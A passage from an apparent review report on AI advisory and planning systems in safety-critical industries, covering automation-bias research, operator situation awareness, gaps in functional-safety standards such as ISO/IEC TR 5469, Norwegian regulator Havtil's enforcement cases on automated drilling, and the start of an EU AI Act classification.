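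The choice of participants considerably affects how much automation bias a study finds. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which domain experts did a realistic task, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. Some of the automation bias reported in the literature probably occurred because participants had no reason to check the advice.

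### What happens when automation stops

The best-known evidence on older automation is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises as a machine goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or does more of the work within a stage. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

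| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation helped while it worked but left people worse off when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The loss was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as when a dashboard recommends what to do instead of only showing a diagnosis. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

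For advisory systems, a bigger problem is that "failure" here meant a complete breakdown, so participants knew the machine had stopped and had to do the task by hand. When people followed wrong advice without noticing, the analysis counted this only as one sign of poor situation awareness, combined with other measures such as questionnaires.

The participants were also mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. As automation increased, routine performance improved in one of those four, worsened in another and did not change in the other two.

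In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the effect on licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures, with different amounts of the work automated, in a full-scope simulator that reproduces a whole control room. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what was predicted. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

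Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. They have a point, because the effect is a trade-off, and testing it requires automation that improves routine performance. Automation brought no such improvement in the figures that Jamieson and Skraaning had given earlier for what seems to be the same experiment. But the rise in awareness among these professional crews still needs explaining. Automating the routine steps of a procedure may have left them more attention for the plant. The experiment is good evidence that automation need not put a trained crew out of the loop, though it tested procedure automation rather than advice from a learned model.

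### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

The experiment closest to the systems at issue was run at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy with partners in Ireland and Denmark. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then ran a simulated formaldehyde plant for an hour. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms, and a second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by importance. A third had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had on-screen procedures and an AI adviser.

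The adviser combined a probability model, based on the plant's physical equations, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from trial and error. The probability model predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and chose the actions with the best expected outcome. When the automatic control of a nitrogen valve failed, for example, it recommended setting the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. An agent then narrowed this to 5.6. If the agent's number had fallen outside the range, the software would have discarded it.

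A 2024 article in the journal *Processes* compared 25 people who had an automated adviser with 23 who did not. Those with the adviser reacted faster and performed better on the two easier faults, but the groups did not differ significantly on the hardest. Those with the adviser also felt less frustrated, although their overall workload scores were no lower.

To measure situation awareness, an experimenter asked participants during each fault about the state of the plant and what they expected to happen. Those with the adviser scored significantly lower than those without it. Participants also rated their own awareness afterwards, and the two groups' ratings did not differ. People with the adviser seem to have understood less about the plant without realising it, so a company cannot rely on asking its operators whether they still feel in control. The team suspects that participants relied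 too much on the adviser, and suggests using such advice only when there is no time to work through the ordinary procedure.

Amazu and colleagues saw the opposite problem in many participants, who chose the on-screen procedures over the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions straight away. The participants did not follow human advice very faithfully either. In the hardest scenario, none of them followed a supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone.

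None of the three faults was built around wrong advice, so the results show how an adviser affects speed and awareness but not how many errors people would have caught. Control-room researchers could copy the design of the medical experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Each participant worked through 12 emergency cases, three without AI, three with a display that organised the information and six with recommendations added. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. They put these errors in borderline cases, where a real system could plausibly go wrong, and warned participants only that the system could make mistakes. This design can separate the effect of seeing better information from the effect of being told what to do.

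### Explainability and transparency

Designers often hope people will catch more errors if the system shows its workings. Markussen and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns why a model gave a particular output, from transparency, which concerns what the system is doing now and will do next. The driller's warning tool could explain a kick warning by showing that it rests mainly on rising flow out of the well. The driller would learn from this how the tool tends to work. The tool would be transparent if the screen also showed that it had received no flow reading for the past four minutes, which would give the driller a reason to distrust it now.

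Many researchers use "transparency" for both. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) used this broader definition in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screening 1,575 papers and finding 17 suitable experiments. Nine were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops, and one was nuclear. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency generally improved their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload, but the results varied with the task and the display.

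*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment the team then ran itself. They showed 34 ship's navigators 16 traffic situations, along with the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Four versions of the display revealed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload, and in heavy traffic it offset the loss of comprehension that complexity otherwise caused. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. A driller facing a kick may not have that extra time, although a maintenance planner does.

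The display in that experiment was unusually well prepared. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, the design work began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators. A supplier that adds a panel of explanations to an existing product should probably expect weaker results. The lead researcher, Koen van de Merwe, works at DNV and co-wrote DNV's report for Havtil, so the report's support for transparency is not independent confirmation of these results.

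Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped people working with automation of individual components, but a further experiment failed to reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. They advise caution in extending the principle to systems that behave more like an agent, as an AI adviser may well do.

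### Knowing the process or knowing the algorithm

An explanation also comes from the system whose output is in doubt. If the adviser's temperature sensor has drifted, its explanation for raising the feed rate will be that the reactor is cool. This is the main reason to take seriously Markussen and colleagues' view that knowing the process usually helps an operator more than knowing the algorithm. If no alarm sounds, the operator has only the raw measurements to go on, and knowing how a neural network adjusts its weights does not help in interpreting them.

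Markussen and colleagues offer this as a judgement and cite no experiment that compares operators trained in one with operators trained in the other. The pathology results show that subject expertise is not enough, since the people who gave up 38 correct answers were experts. Experience of the process also cannot teach operators where the tool is unreliable. A driller with 30 years on rigs cannot know that the training data left out a certain kind of rock unless somebody says so. The claim is therefore more convincing about an algorithm's inner workings than about its limits, and Markussen and colleagues themselves want systems to warn operators when the output may be wrong.

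### Advice in fluent language

Language models add the problem of persuasive wording. Conventional automation gives a number or a warning light, while a language model also gives fluent reasons for its recommendation, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* identifies as a source of extra credibility. Markussen and colleagues also worry that people who use these models all day for low-stakes tasks such as emails and summaries may become desensitised to their shortcomings and trust them just as much in work where mistakes can kill.

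A well-written but false explanation could plausibly mislead the operator who reads it, but there is little evidence of this from control rooms. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which examines how a language model's explanations of an automated agent go wrong, takes this effect as its central assumption and states plainly that it was not tested. The study compared the explanations with the facts and involved no operators.

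*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) also reports on the quality of the output. It describes a language model that advises operators using live data from a test rig for small nuclear reactors. The model related 31 measurements to one another and correctly concluded that the rig was producing no power because the control rods were fully inserted, although the electrical readings might have suggested a fault. It recommended moving in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, flagged impossible readings such as negative flow, and asked for more information when the situation was unclear. This is good advice, and asking for more information is much safer than guessing. However, a long run of good advice also leads people to stop checking, and these results cannot show whether an operator would notice the first bad recommendation.

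Language models may also influence the opinions of engineers who write with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions towards those it suggested. If the same happens with risk assessments, an engineer who reviews an AI-drafted assessment may already share its blind spots.

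HSE has begun to study how people use automated advice, and its plans for 2026/27 include a project called ThinkSHARP. The project examines how cognitive offloading, or handing a tool some of the thinking a person would otherwise do, affects human performance in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. In March 2026, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey on how they use AI in decisions and problem solving, with an optional follow-up interview. A firm called Emlyn Square ran the survey, which was open until 17 April, and the Challenge Fund of the UK's AI Security Institute funded it. A survey and interviews can show where professionals have started to rely on AI. They are less suited to measuring how often people miss its mistakes, because respondents cannot report mistakes they did not notice.

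### From the simulator to the control room

There is good evidence that automated advice can help. It made the Turin participants faster on two of three faults, it corrected 29 wrong judgements by pathologists, and in the 2014 meta-analysis more automation usually meant better performance as long as it worked. The evidence on how people cope with wrong advice is much weaker, especially for AI. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, searched for studies in which the intended users worked with an AI system in a safety-critical industry, and only 13 of 481 articles qualified. The most common measures were users' own perceptions, attitudes and trust, although self-ratings were the measure that missed the loss of awareness in Turin.

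Student samples probably exaggerate some problems, because a student with an hour's training has little basis for challenging an adviser. An experienced operator knows what a healthy reactor looks like and has good reason to care. Simulator studies probably hide other problems, because volunteers in a two-hour session expect something to go wrong, unlike an operator whose adviser has been right for eight months. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, one recommendation in four was wrong. The worked example assumed one dangerous recommendation in ten years, and no experiment can reproduce the complacency that might develop over such a long period without one. Loss of skill also develops too slowly to detect in a two-hour session.

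A company can still test its own operators by hiding a manageable number of wrong recommendations in ordinary simulator training. If the operators catch them all, it would need 29 errors to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If they miss one, it would need 46 in total. The company should spread the errors over many crews and sessions, since operators who have just caught two in a morning will be looking for a third. The result would apply only to errors like the ones planted, and only if operators are as alert on an ordinary night shift as they are in training.

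## Why few standards cover advisory and planning systems

Markussen and colleagues found "few established standards" for advisory and planning systems, which leaves open how much the existing standards cover. If a drilling company hid 29 wrong recommendations in its simulator training and the crews caught every one, the company would learn something useful, but no established standard would have required the test or set a pass mark for it.

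A document covers an advisory or planning system if an engineer can use it to decide whether the system is fit for a stated use. The document must apply even when the system performs no safety function, and it must address both learned models and the user's decision. Its criteria must be testable, so that two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict.

### How the candidates measure up

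IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, are the obvious candidates for covering advisory and planning systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO 13374 covers the processing of condition monitoring data, and DNV-RP-A204 covers the assurance of digital twins.

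Two more candidates come from control-room practice. IEC 62682 is the international standard for managing alarm systems in process plants. NUREG-0700 contains the guidelines that the US nuclear regulator's staff use to review control-room displays and controls, including computerised support for operators. The table rates each candidate by purpose and scope.

| Document | Applies to an AI adviser or planner? | Testable criteria? | Learned models? | User's decision? |
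|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | Only if a safety function relies on it | Yes, strict | No | Barely |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Only in relation to a safety function | No, guidance only | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes, as to any AI | For the organisation, not the advice | Yes | In general terms |
| ISO 13374, DNV-RP-A204 | Condition monitoring and digital twins only | For data and models | Partly | Little |
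| IEC 62682 | Only if its output counts as an alarm | Yes, for alarms | No | Yes, for alarms |
| NUREG-0700 | In nuclear control rooms | For the display | No | Yes, through the display |

No row in the table meets all four criteria. For the driller's kick-warning tool, IEC 61508 does not apply if the company claims no risk reduction for the tool. The supplier may be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that is evidence about the supplier's management, and a certified supplier could still sell a tool that misses one kick in three. If the company treats the warning as an alarm, IEC 62682 provides a method for defining the driller's response and keeping the number of alarms manageable, but it sets no limit on how often the model may miss a kick.

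Norway's guidelines also point companies to DNV-RP-A203, a procedure for qualifying new technology. Markussen and colleagues consider it relevant to AI but insufficient, because DNV wrote it mainly for physical components and it has little on software.

Companies can therefore find established documents on managing AI, designing alarms, reviewing displays and handling machine data. But no established document sets a pass mark for the advice itself when it comes from a learned model outside any safety function and reaches the people who will act on it. General guidance such as DNV-RP-0671 and the European aviation regulator's papers goes some way towards setting one. Planning systems have the least coverage, because the only documents in the table that plainly apply to a lifting plan are the general ones on managing AI.

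### The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 is the one candidate that connects AI with safety functions. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), grades AI by how closely it is tied to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to trip a reactor |
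| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | Diagnostics inside the system |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that helps write the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, with no automated decision by the function | A tool that helps develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often the plant needs its safety system |
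| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control | AI confined to a separate software environment |

The diagnostics, the change in demand and the separate software environment are ISO/IEC's own examples, and the other three are illustrations. A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I AI fully under existing functional safety standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A short set of hand-written rules might be class I, while a large neural network would be much harder to place in that class.

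Most advisers in the earlier examples belong at level C. The reactor adviser that recommends feed rates changes how often the temperature trip has to act. A maintenance tool whose advice leads a company to test a shutdown valve less often affects the safety function more directly. According to ISO/IEC, level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. This description fits a helpful extra warning better than the maintenance tool.

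The scale works badly for planning. A crane-planning program on an office computer is well separated from every safety function on the platform, so on a literal reading it belongs at level D. But if it routes a heavy load over live pipework, no trip will detect the mistake. The program is graded low because there is no safety function for it to affect, which is also why the mistake is so dangerous. ISO/IEC did not design the scale for lifting plans, so this is a limit of its scope more than an error, but a company could easily mistake level D for a finding of low risk.

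TR 5469 also leaves out most of what someone assessing AI advice would want. IEC 61508 recognises three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: design the hazard out, add guards and protective devices, and give information to end users. Advice to an operator most closely resembles the third step. The final draft of TR 5469 provides no method for AI used in the first or third step, and the published report, ISO/IEC (2024), again ties functional safety to the second.

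### A hydrogen-leak adviser at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) provides a good test of the levels. It describes an adviser designed for operators who transfer compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship's tank. Hydrogen burns at concentrations of 4% to 75% in air. An independent emergency shutdown system with no AI closes the valves automatically when sensors detect 4%. The adviser is meant to warn operators earlier, so that they can avoid a costly shutdown by slowing the transfer, turning on ventilation or starting water sprinklers.

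Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread, with a confidence range for each prediction. The forecast takes seconds, compared with hours for a detailed physical simulation. The researchers trained and tested the system on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long, and they call it a proof of concept.

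Flehmig and colleagues place the adviser at level D. They argue that the shutdown has its own conventional logic, and that the adviser only makes recommendations and cannot stop the valves from closing. This is a strong argument about the shutdown itself. If the shutdown's probability of failure on demand was 0.005 before the company installed the adviser, it is still 0.005 afterwards.

But the adviser's purpose is to reduce how often the gas reaches 4%, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. Suppose that without the adviser, leaks reach this limit once every five years. With a failure probability of 0.005, the shutdown would fail when needed once every 1,000 years on average. If early warnings let operators stop half of these leaks in time, it would fail once every 2,000 years. If operators come to rely on the forecasts, delay acting when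 the forecasts look reassuring and let twice as many leaks reach the limit, it would fail once every 500 years. The adviser would leave the failure rate unchanged only if operators ignored it or its good and bad effects cancelled out. By ISO/IEC's example, the adviser therefore belongs at level C as soon as operators act on its output.

The system could realistically give operators false reassurance. Its neural networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram a second, which were rare in the training data, and its forecasts depend on those estimates. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system would understate the danger when the leak is worst. When the concentration forecasts used the estimated leak rate, they were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average, against a flammability limit of 4%. An operator mostly needs to know how accurate the forecasts are near that limit, but the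 average concentration in the test data was about 10%, so the 2.5-point figure also includes errors far above the limit, where the gas is flammable either way.

The separation is also incomplete because the adviser uses copies of readings from the shutdown system's sensors. It cannot corrupt those sensors, but if they read low, the forecast may look safe while the shutdown stays inactive. The shutdown acts only at 4%, when the gas at that sensor can already burn, so preventing a flammable cloud depends on the operators and on what the screen has led them to expect.

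Flehmig and colleagues propose sensible safeguards, including a check on incoming data and a monitor for situations unlike the training data, but they have not yet built these in detail. They also want operators to act cautiously when the forecast is uncertain. But they take a grade of level D to mean that existing risk reduction measures are enough and that even models that keep updating in service are acceptable. A company that accepted this would have little reason to test how its operators use the forecasts.

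### The specification in preparation

ISO and IEC are following the technical report with a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. Part 1 will hold the requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme in May 2024. National standards bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues still describe the specification as under development.

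The planned scope does not mention advice to operators. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three uses: AI within a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2 describes the intended readers as professionals who build AI into safety functions.

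An adviser could still come within the scope indirectly. A conventional temperature trip that protects a reactor from a bad recommendation is arguably a safety function protecting a system that uses AI. The specification might then help engineers design the trip, but it would not necessarily require anyone to test the recommendation or the operator's response. The third use would apply to a language model that helped an engineer design the trip, but the same model would be outside the scope when drafting a lifting plan.

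Even for engineering tools, testing the software may miss the main problem, which is how its output affects the engineer's thinking. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, notes that an annex to part 1 covers qualifying AI tools but does not address this effect. Siddique argues that an AI-drafted hazard analysis can narrow the hazards a reviewer considers, draw effort into checking what is on the page, make the reviewer doubt hazards the AI left out, and encourage managers to cut the time for the work. In Siddique's model these effects multiply, so if each one left an engineer with 80% of their remaining ability to find hazards, all four would leave 41%.

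The model is theoretical, so such percentages are not measurements. But a standard could use its prediction that the same AI will do less damage if engineers complete their own analysis before they see its draft. The draft then cannot shape their first list of hazards. Siddique therefore wants assessors to qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool alone. This would suit advisory systems too, since the order in which a driller sees the gauges and the recommendation may matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

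The specification therefore concentrates on safety systems, although companies are adopting AI first for advice. This focus is reasonable because a failed safety function can kill people directly. The joint working group also combines a committee on AI with one on functional safety, so its members naturally start from safety functions. Meanwhile, companies are introducing advisory systems without an equivalent document.

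### Explanations for the gap

The most convincing explanation is that the petroleum industry imposes strict integrity requirements only on independent barriers, as Markussen and colleagues report, and advisory systems are not barriers. This explains why advisory systems are not subject to the strictest rules. It does not explain why they lack even a lighter standard, because process control systems are not barriers either, yet they have their own NORSOK standards.

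Advisory and planning systems probably have few standards in part because companies have treated advice as office software. Markussen and colleagues distinguish operational technology, which runs the plant, from information technology, which handles data, and observe that the boundary is blurring. When a planning tool produced a chart for a meeting, several people could catch its errors before they reached the plant. Those people have less chance to intervene when a tool sends its output straight to the drill floor. This history fits the pattern of standards well, but Markussen and colleagues offer it as a description of the industry and do not test it against other causes.

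The variety of uses is another explanation, but only a partial one. A forecast of wear in a blowout preventer, a crane route and a recommended feed rate have so little in common that no single specification could list the right output for all three. A standard could still provide a shared method for deciding how much evidence each use needs. IEC 61508 already applies to both blade guards and railway signals, because it leaves each project to specify its own function.

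The lack of agreed test methods is a more serious obstacle. Engineers normally check a software change by regression testing, which means rerunning old tests and looking for different results. Markussen and colleagues point out that this is a problem for nondeterministic AI, because the change may not have caused the difference. Testers can run each case many times and compare the spread of results, but someone must decide how much spread is acceptable.

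Plans are also difficult to assess because experts may disagree about the right answer. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. No one can verify before the system enters service that an analysis has found every hazard. Both points seem likely to apply to drilling programmes and lifting plans. A tester can still reject a plan that breaks a known rule, such as a ban on lifting over live pipework, but a plan that follows every known rule may still be unsafe.

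Experience in service might also provide evidence. Under the "proven-in-use" approach from conventional software, a supplier documents the conditions of use, shows a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures, and demonstrates that any differences in the new application do not matter. Flehmig and colleagues discuss applying this to AI, using the training data to define the permitted conditions. They concede that models learned from data cannot currently be shown to achieve the very low failure rates that safety functions require. An advisory system may not need rates that low, but it does need effective failure reporting, and Havtil has seen no systematic reporting of AI incidents inside companies. Retraining may also weaken the claim, because the record is for an earlier version of the model.

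Missing tests do not fully explain the gap either. IEC 61508 addresses a similar problem in ordinary software by regulating the development process, though there is no agreed equivalent for learned models. This obstacle mainly affects the model, so a standard could still require separate gauges for the operator or a simulator test with planted errors.

Performance-based regulation is the weakest explanation. Havtil's rules mostly state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the means, so companies have no list of requirements for AI. But the same approach has produced plenty of standards for other equipment. A Norwegian company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume it meets the regulations, while one that doesn't must document that its own solution is at least as good. This gives companies a strong incentive to write shared standards. Performance-based regulation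 may delay standards for a new technology, since each company can begin with its own procedures, but it doesn't explain why advisory systems in particular lack them.

The gap probably arose mainly because standards focused on barriers and advice was treated as office software. The lack of agreed methods for learned models now makes it harder to close.

### The case against a new standard

Filling the gap may not require a new standard. Markussen and colleagues themselves provide much of the argument for this view. They argue that AI that puts a process into an unsafe state is often only a special case of software doing so, and that the industry's existing strategies remain relevant. Protecting a process with independent barriers is often far easier than proving that an AI model is safe in isolation. A company that assumes any recommendation may be wrong, and can contain the consequences,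 does not need to settle every question about the model.

A new standard could also do harm. Operators might check a certified advisory system less carefully than an uncertified one. Detailed requirements for today's models could soon be out of date. A supplier might also spend money on documentation when a second temperature sensor would have done more good.

Like the argument for lighter assurance, this case is strong for the reactor's feed rate but much weaker for the tank transfer or the crane route, where no trip can detect the mistake. Markussen and colleagues also warn that current ways of handling software risk may not be effective for AI. They recommend that the industry write joint guidelines, partly so that each company does not have to prove its own approach from scratch.

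Such guidelines could be fairly short if they started with how dangerous advice is detected. For each kind of dangerous advice, the company would name the barrier that catches it and the information that barrier relies on. Where only a person can catch the mistake, the guidelines could set a pass mark for tests of whether people notice planted errors.

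## What law and regulators require where no standard exists

No standard sets how many kicks a drilling company's warning tool may miss, but the company still has legal duties. Norwegian offshore law requires the company to maintain a prudent level of safety but lets it choose how. Claiming to be prudent is not enough, because the company must also keep evidence that it plans and carries out its work prudently, and give that evidence to the regulator. A company without this evidence is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong.

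Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to operators, rig owners and onshore plants, lists existing regulations with examples of how they apply to AI, but adds no rules. Havtil states that AI used in planning and decision support can affect safety directly and indirectly, so a tool that needs no safety integrity level (SIL) still falls under the regulations.

Companies must choose the solutions that reduce risk most, unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit. If they know too little about a solution's effects, they must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Havtil explains that since 2015 the regulations have also defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Ignorance about a model therefore counts as part of its risk. If two kick-warning tools have the same reported accuracy, but only one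 supplier will disclose which wells the training data came from, the drilling company has a legal reason to prefer that supplier, even at a somewhat higher price.

### What the regulations ask of an adviser or planner

Before a company makes a decision, it must consider the consequences for health, safety and the environment, and state its assumptions so that people can follow them up. Havtil applies this requirement to decisions informed by AI. For example, a lifting plan may depend on the assumption that the crew has depressurised the pipework under the crane's route. If the planning software shows only the route, people on deck will not know to check that assumption.

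The rules on analyses require recognised and suitable models, methods and data. For AI, Havtil wants companies to show the model's purpose and the limitations of its data. Companies should also warn users that results may be wrong because of faulty training, outdated data or differences between the training data and real operations. A company that buys the tool must obtain the supplier's technical documentation, which may include details of training, testing and validation.

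The rule on new technology comes closest to requiring a test of the advice itself. It requires a process called qualification, in which a company must draw up criteria for development, testing and use that represent the real conditions of use, and must then demonstrate that the technology can meet the legal requirements. Havtil expects the tests to cover accident situations as well as normal operation, with criteria for how people, the AI and the organisation work together. Hiding wrong recommendations in simulator training would be a good way to meet that last expectation, though Havtil does not prescribe it.

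Operator displays must reduce the risk of mistakes and present information that is correct and easy to understand. Havtil takes this to mean that the display has to communicate the limits and uncertainty of the results, and let the user act quickly in critical situations as well as normal ones. This is more workable than a strict reading, which would rule out most advisers because no learned model is always correct. The rule covers equipment for monitoring, controlling and operating machines and processes, which fits the monitor in the doghouse much better than a lifting planner on an office computer. The rules on decisions and analyses are probably more useful for the planner.

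Maintenance duties apply to the AI as well as to the equipment it monitors. Havtil expects a maintenance programme that prevents, finds and corrects failure modes and biases in the model, and that keeps its data in order. If a company uses AI to schedule valve tests and doesn't notice that the model has deteriorated, the valves may deteriorate too.

These duties cover more of the problem than any of the standards, including the user's decision and the planning systems that standards mostly miss. But they set no minimum level of performance. One company could require its tool to detect 70% of simulated kicks and another 95%, and both would have a criterion. Havtil would have to judge whether 70% was prudent without an agreed figure for comparison.

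### How Havtil enforces the duty

Many companies appear to be some way from meeting these duties. Havtil surveyed operating companies and found that they varied in how maturely they managed AI, particularly in overseeing systems, managing risk, following up suppliers and assessing effects on safety. Lootz (2026), in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation to maintenance specialists, listed missing risk assessments, unclear plans for maintaining models and AI systems that companies had not qualified, all amid "FOMO", the fear of missing out. Bergh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation by another Havtil specialist, said that companies assume humans will always intervene if AI fails.

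Havtil's two main enforcement cases concern automated drilling, in which software controls the equipment. They show how the qualification duty works, but not how Havtil would judge an advisory system.

#### Equinor and Novos

In March and April 2022, Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, audited the drilling rig Askepott on Norway's Oseberg field. The rig used Novos, an automated drilling control system. Havtil's *Equinor/KCA Deutag* (2022) records seven breaches. The rig company, KCA Deutag, was responsible for six, including breaches in the design of the operator display, alarm handling and training. The seventh was Equinor's failure to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos.

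Havtil ordered Equinor to write the criteria and complete the qualification by 1 May 2023. It also required compensatory measures by October 2022 to keep drilling safe in the meantime. At that time Equinor was using Novos on five facilities.

Havtil held three follow-up meetings in 2023 and repeatedly asked Equinor to clarify its criteria and explain how they represented real conditions. It then learned through other work that Novos was spreading to more rigs. At a meeting in September 2025, Equinor confirmed this and said it had kept Novos at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", the same level as at the 2022 audit.

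Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), issued on 19 December, called the expansion a serious breach. Before using Novos on any further facility, Equinor had to show through the qualification that the system could meet the legal requirements, with a deadline of 1 June 2026. Equinor had three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy (Havtil, 2025).

As of late November 2026, Havtil's *Notices about orders* showed no further order about Novos. The list does not record whether companies have complied, so it does not show whether Equinor finished the qualification by the deadline.

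#### Vår Energi

In December 2025 Havtil audited automated drilling at Vår Energi, another oil company operating off Norway. Vår Energi had concluded that it did not need to qualify Novos or a second system, Drilltronics. It considered both proven because the industry had used them since 2017, and it relied on the suppliers' own assessments and good reports from other users. Yet Equinor had still rated Novos as ready for first use three months before the audit.

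Vår Energi had decided that three other drilling technologies did need qualification. It had no process for this, so it used its general procedure for managing changes. The company said it followed DNV's procedure for qualifying new technology, but according to Havtil's audit report, the company could show only general goals, not the criteria that DNV's procedure calls for. It also could not explain how it would qualify the various systems working together, beyond the usual commissioning and acceptance tests.

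The regulator found three breaches and issued an order on 5 February (Havtil, 2026). Vår Energi had two weeks to present a binding plan and had to complete the qualification before putting the systems into use.

#### What the cases mean for advice

In both cases, it was enough that the company had not demonstrated that the software met the requirements. Havtil did not have to prove that the software was dangerous. The qualification rule covers any "new technology or new methods", so the same reasoning should apply to a kick-warning tool or a lifting planner. A company could not defend an unqualified advisory tool by pointing out that it had caused no accidents or that other companies were happy with it.

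The Equinor case also shows how slow this kind of regulation can be. Three and a half years passed between the two orders, and Novos spread to more rigs in that time. The second order stopped further expansion but did not require Equinor to switch off the systems already running. Havtil learned of the spread only through other follow-up work, even though a drilling control system is large and visible. A company can introduce an advisory tool as a software update, which a regulator is even less likely to notice.

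Lootz presented a set of questions for tools that predict equipment failure, and these are the nearest indication of how Havtil would examine advice. They include whether the data reveal the equipment's real condition, how uncertainty in the results affects the likelihood of failure or the extent of possible harm, whether the system logs its errors, and how easily staff can detect a wrong result. A company that could answer all of these with evidence would know a good deal about its tool. But the questions are about what a company has considered, and Lootz does not say which answers would be good enough.

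### How the EU AI Act classifies advisory tools

Most of the demanding requirements in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to systems classified as "high-risk", whereas Norwegian offshore law gives the company a general duty that covers every tool. Norway is not an EU member, but Lootz lists the Act and the arrangements for supervising it among Havtil's current activities.

Under the text adopted in 2024, a supplier of industrial software would classify it in five steps:

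1. **Is it an AI system?** Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the definition, although DNV counts such programs as AI.
2. **Is it part of a regulated product?** AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as certain pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law.
3. **Is its use listed in Annex III?** The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name oil production, refining or chemical manufacture.
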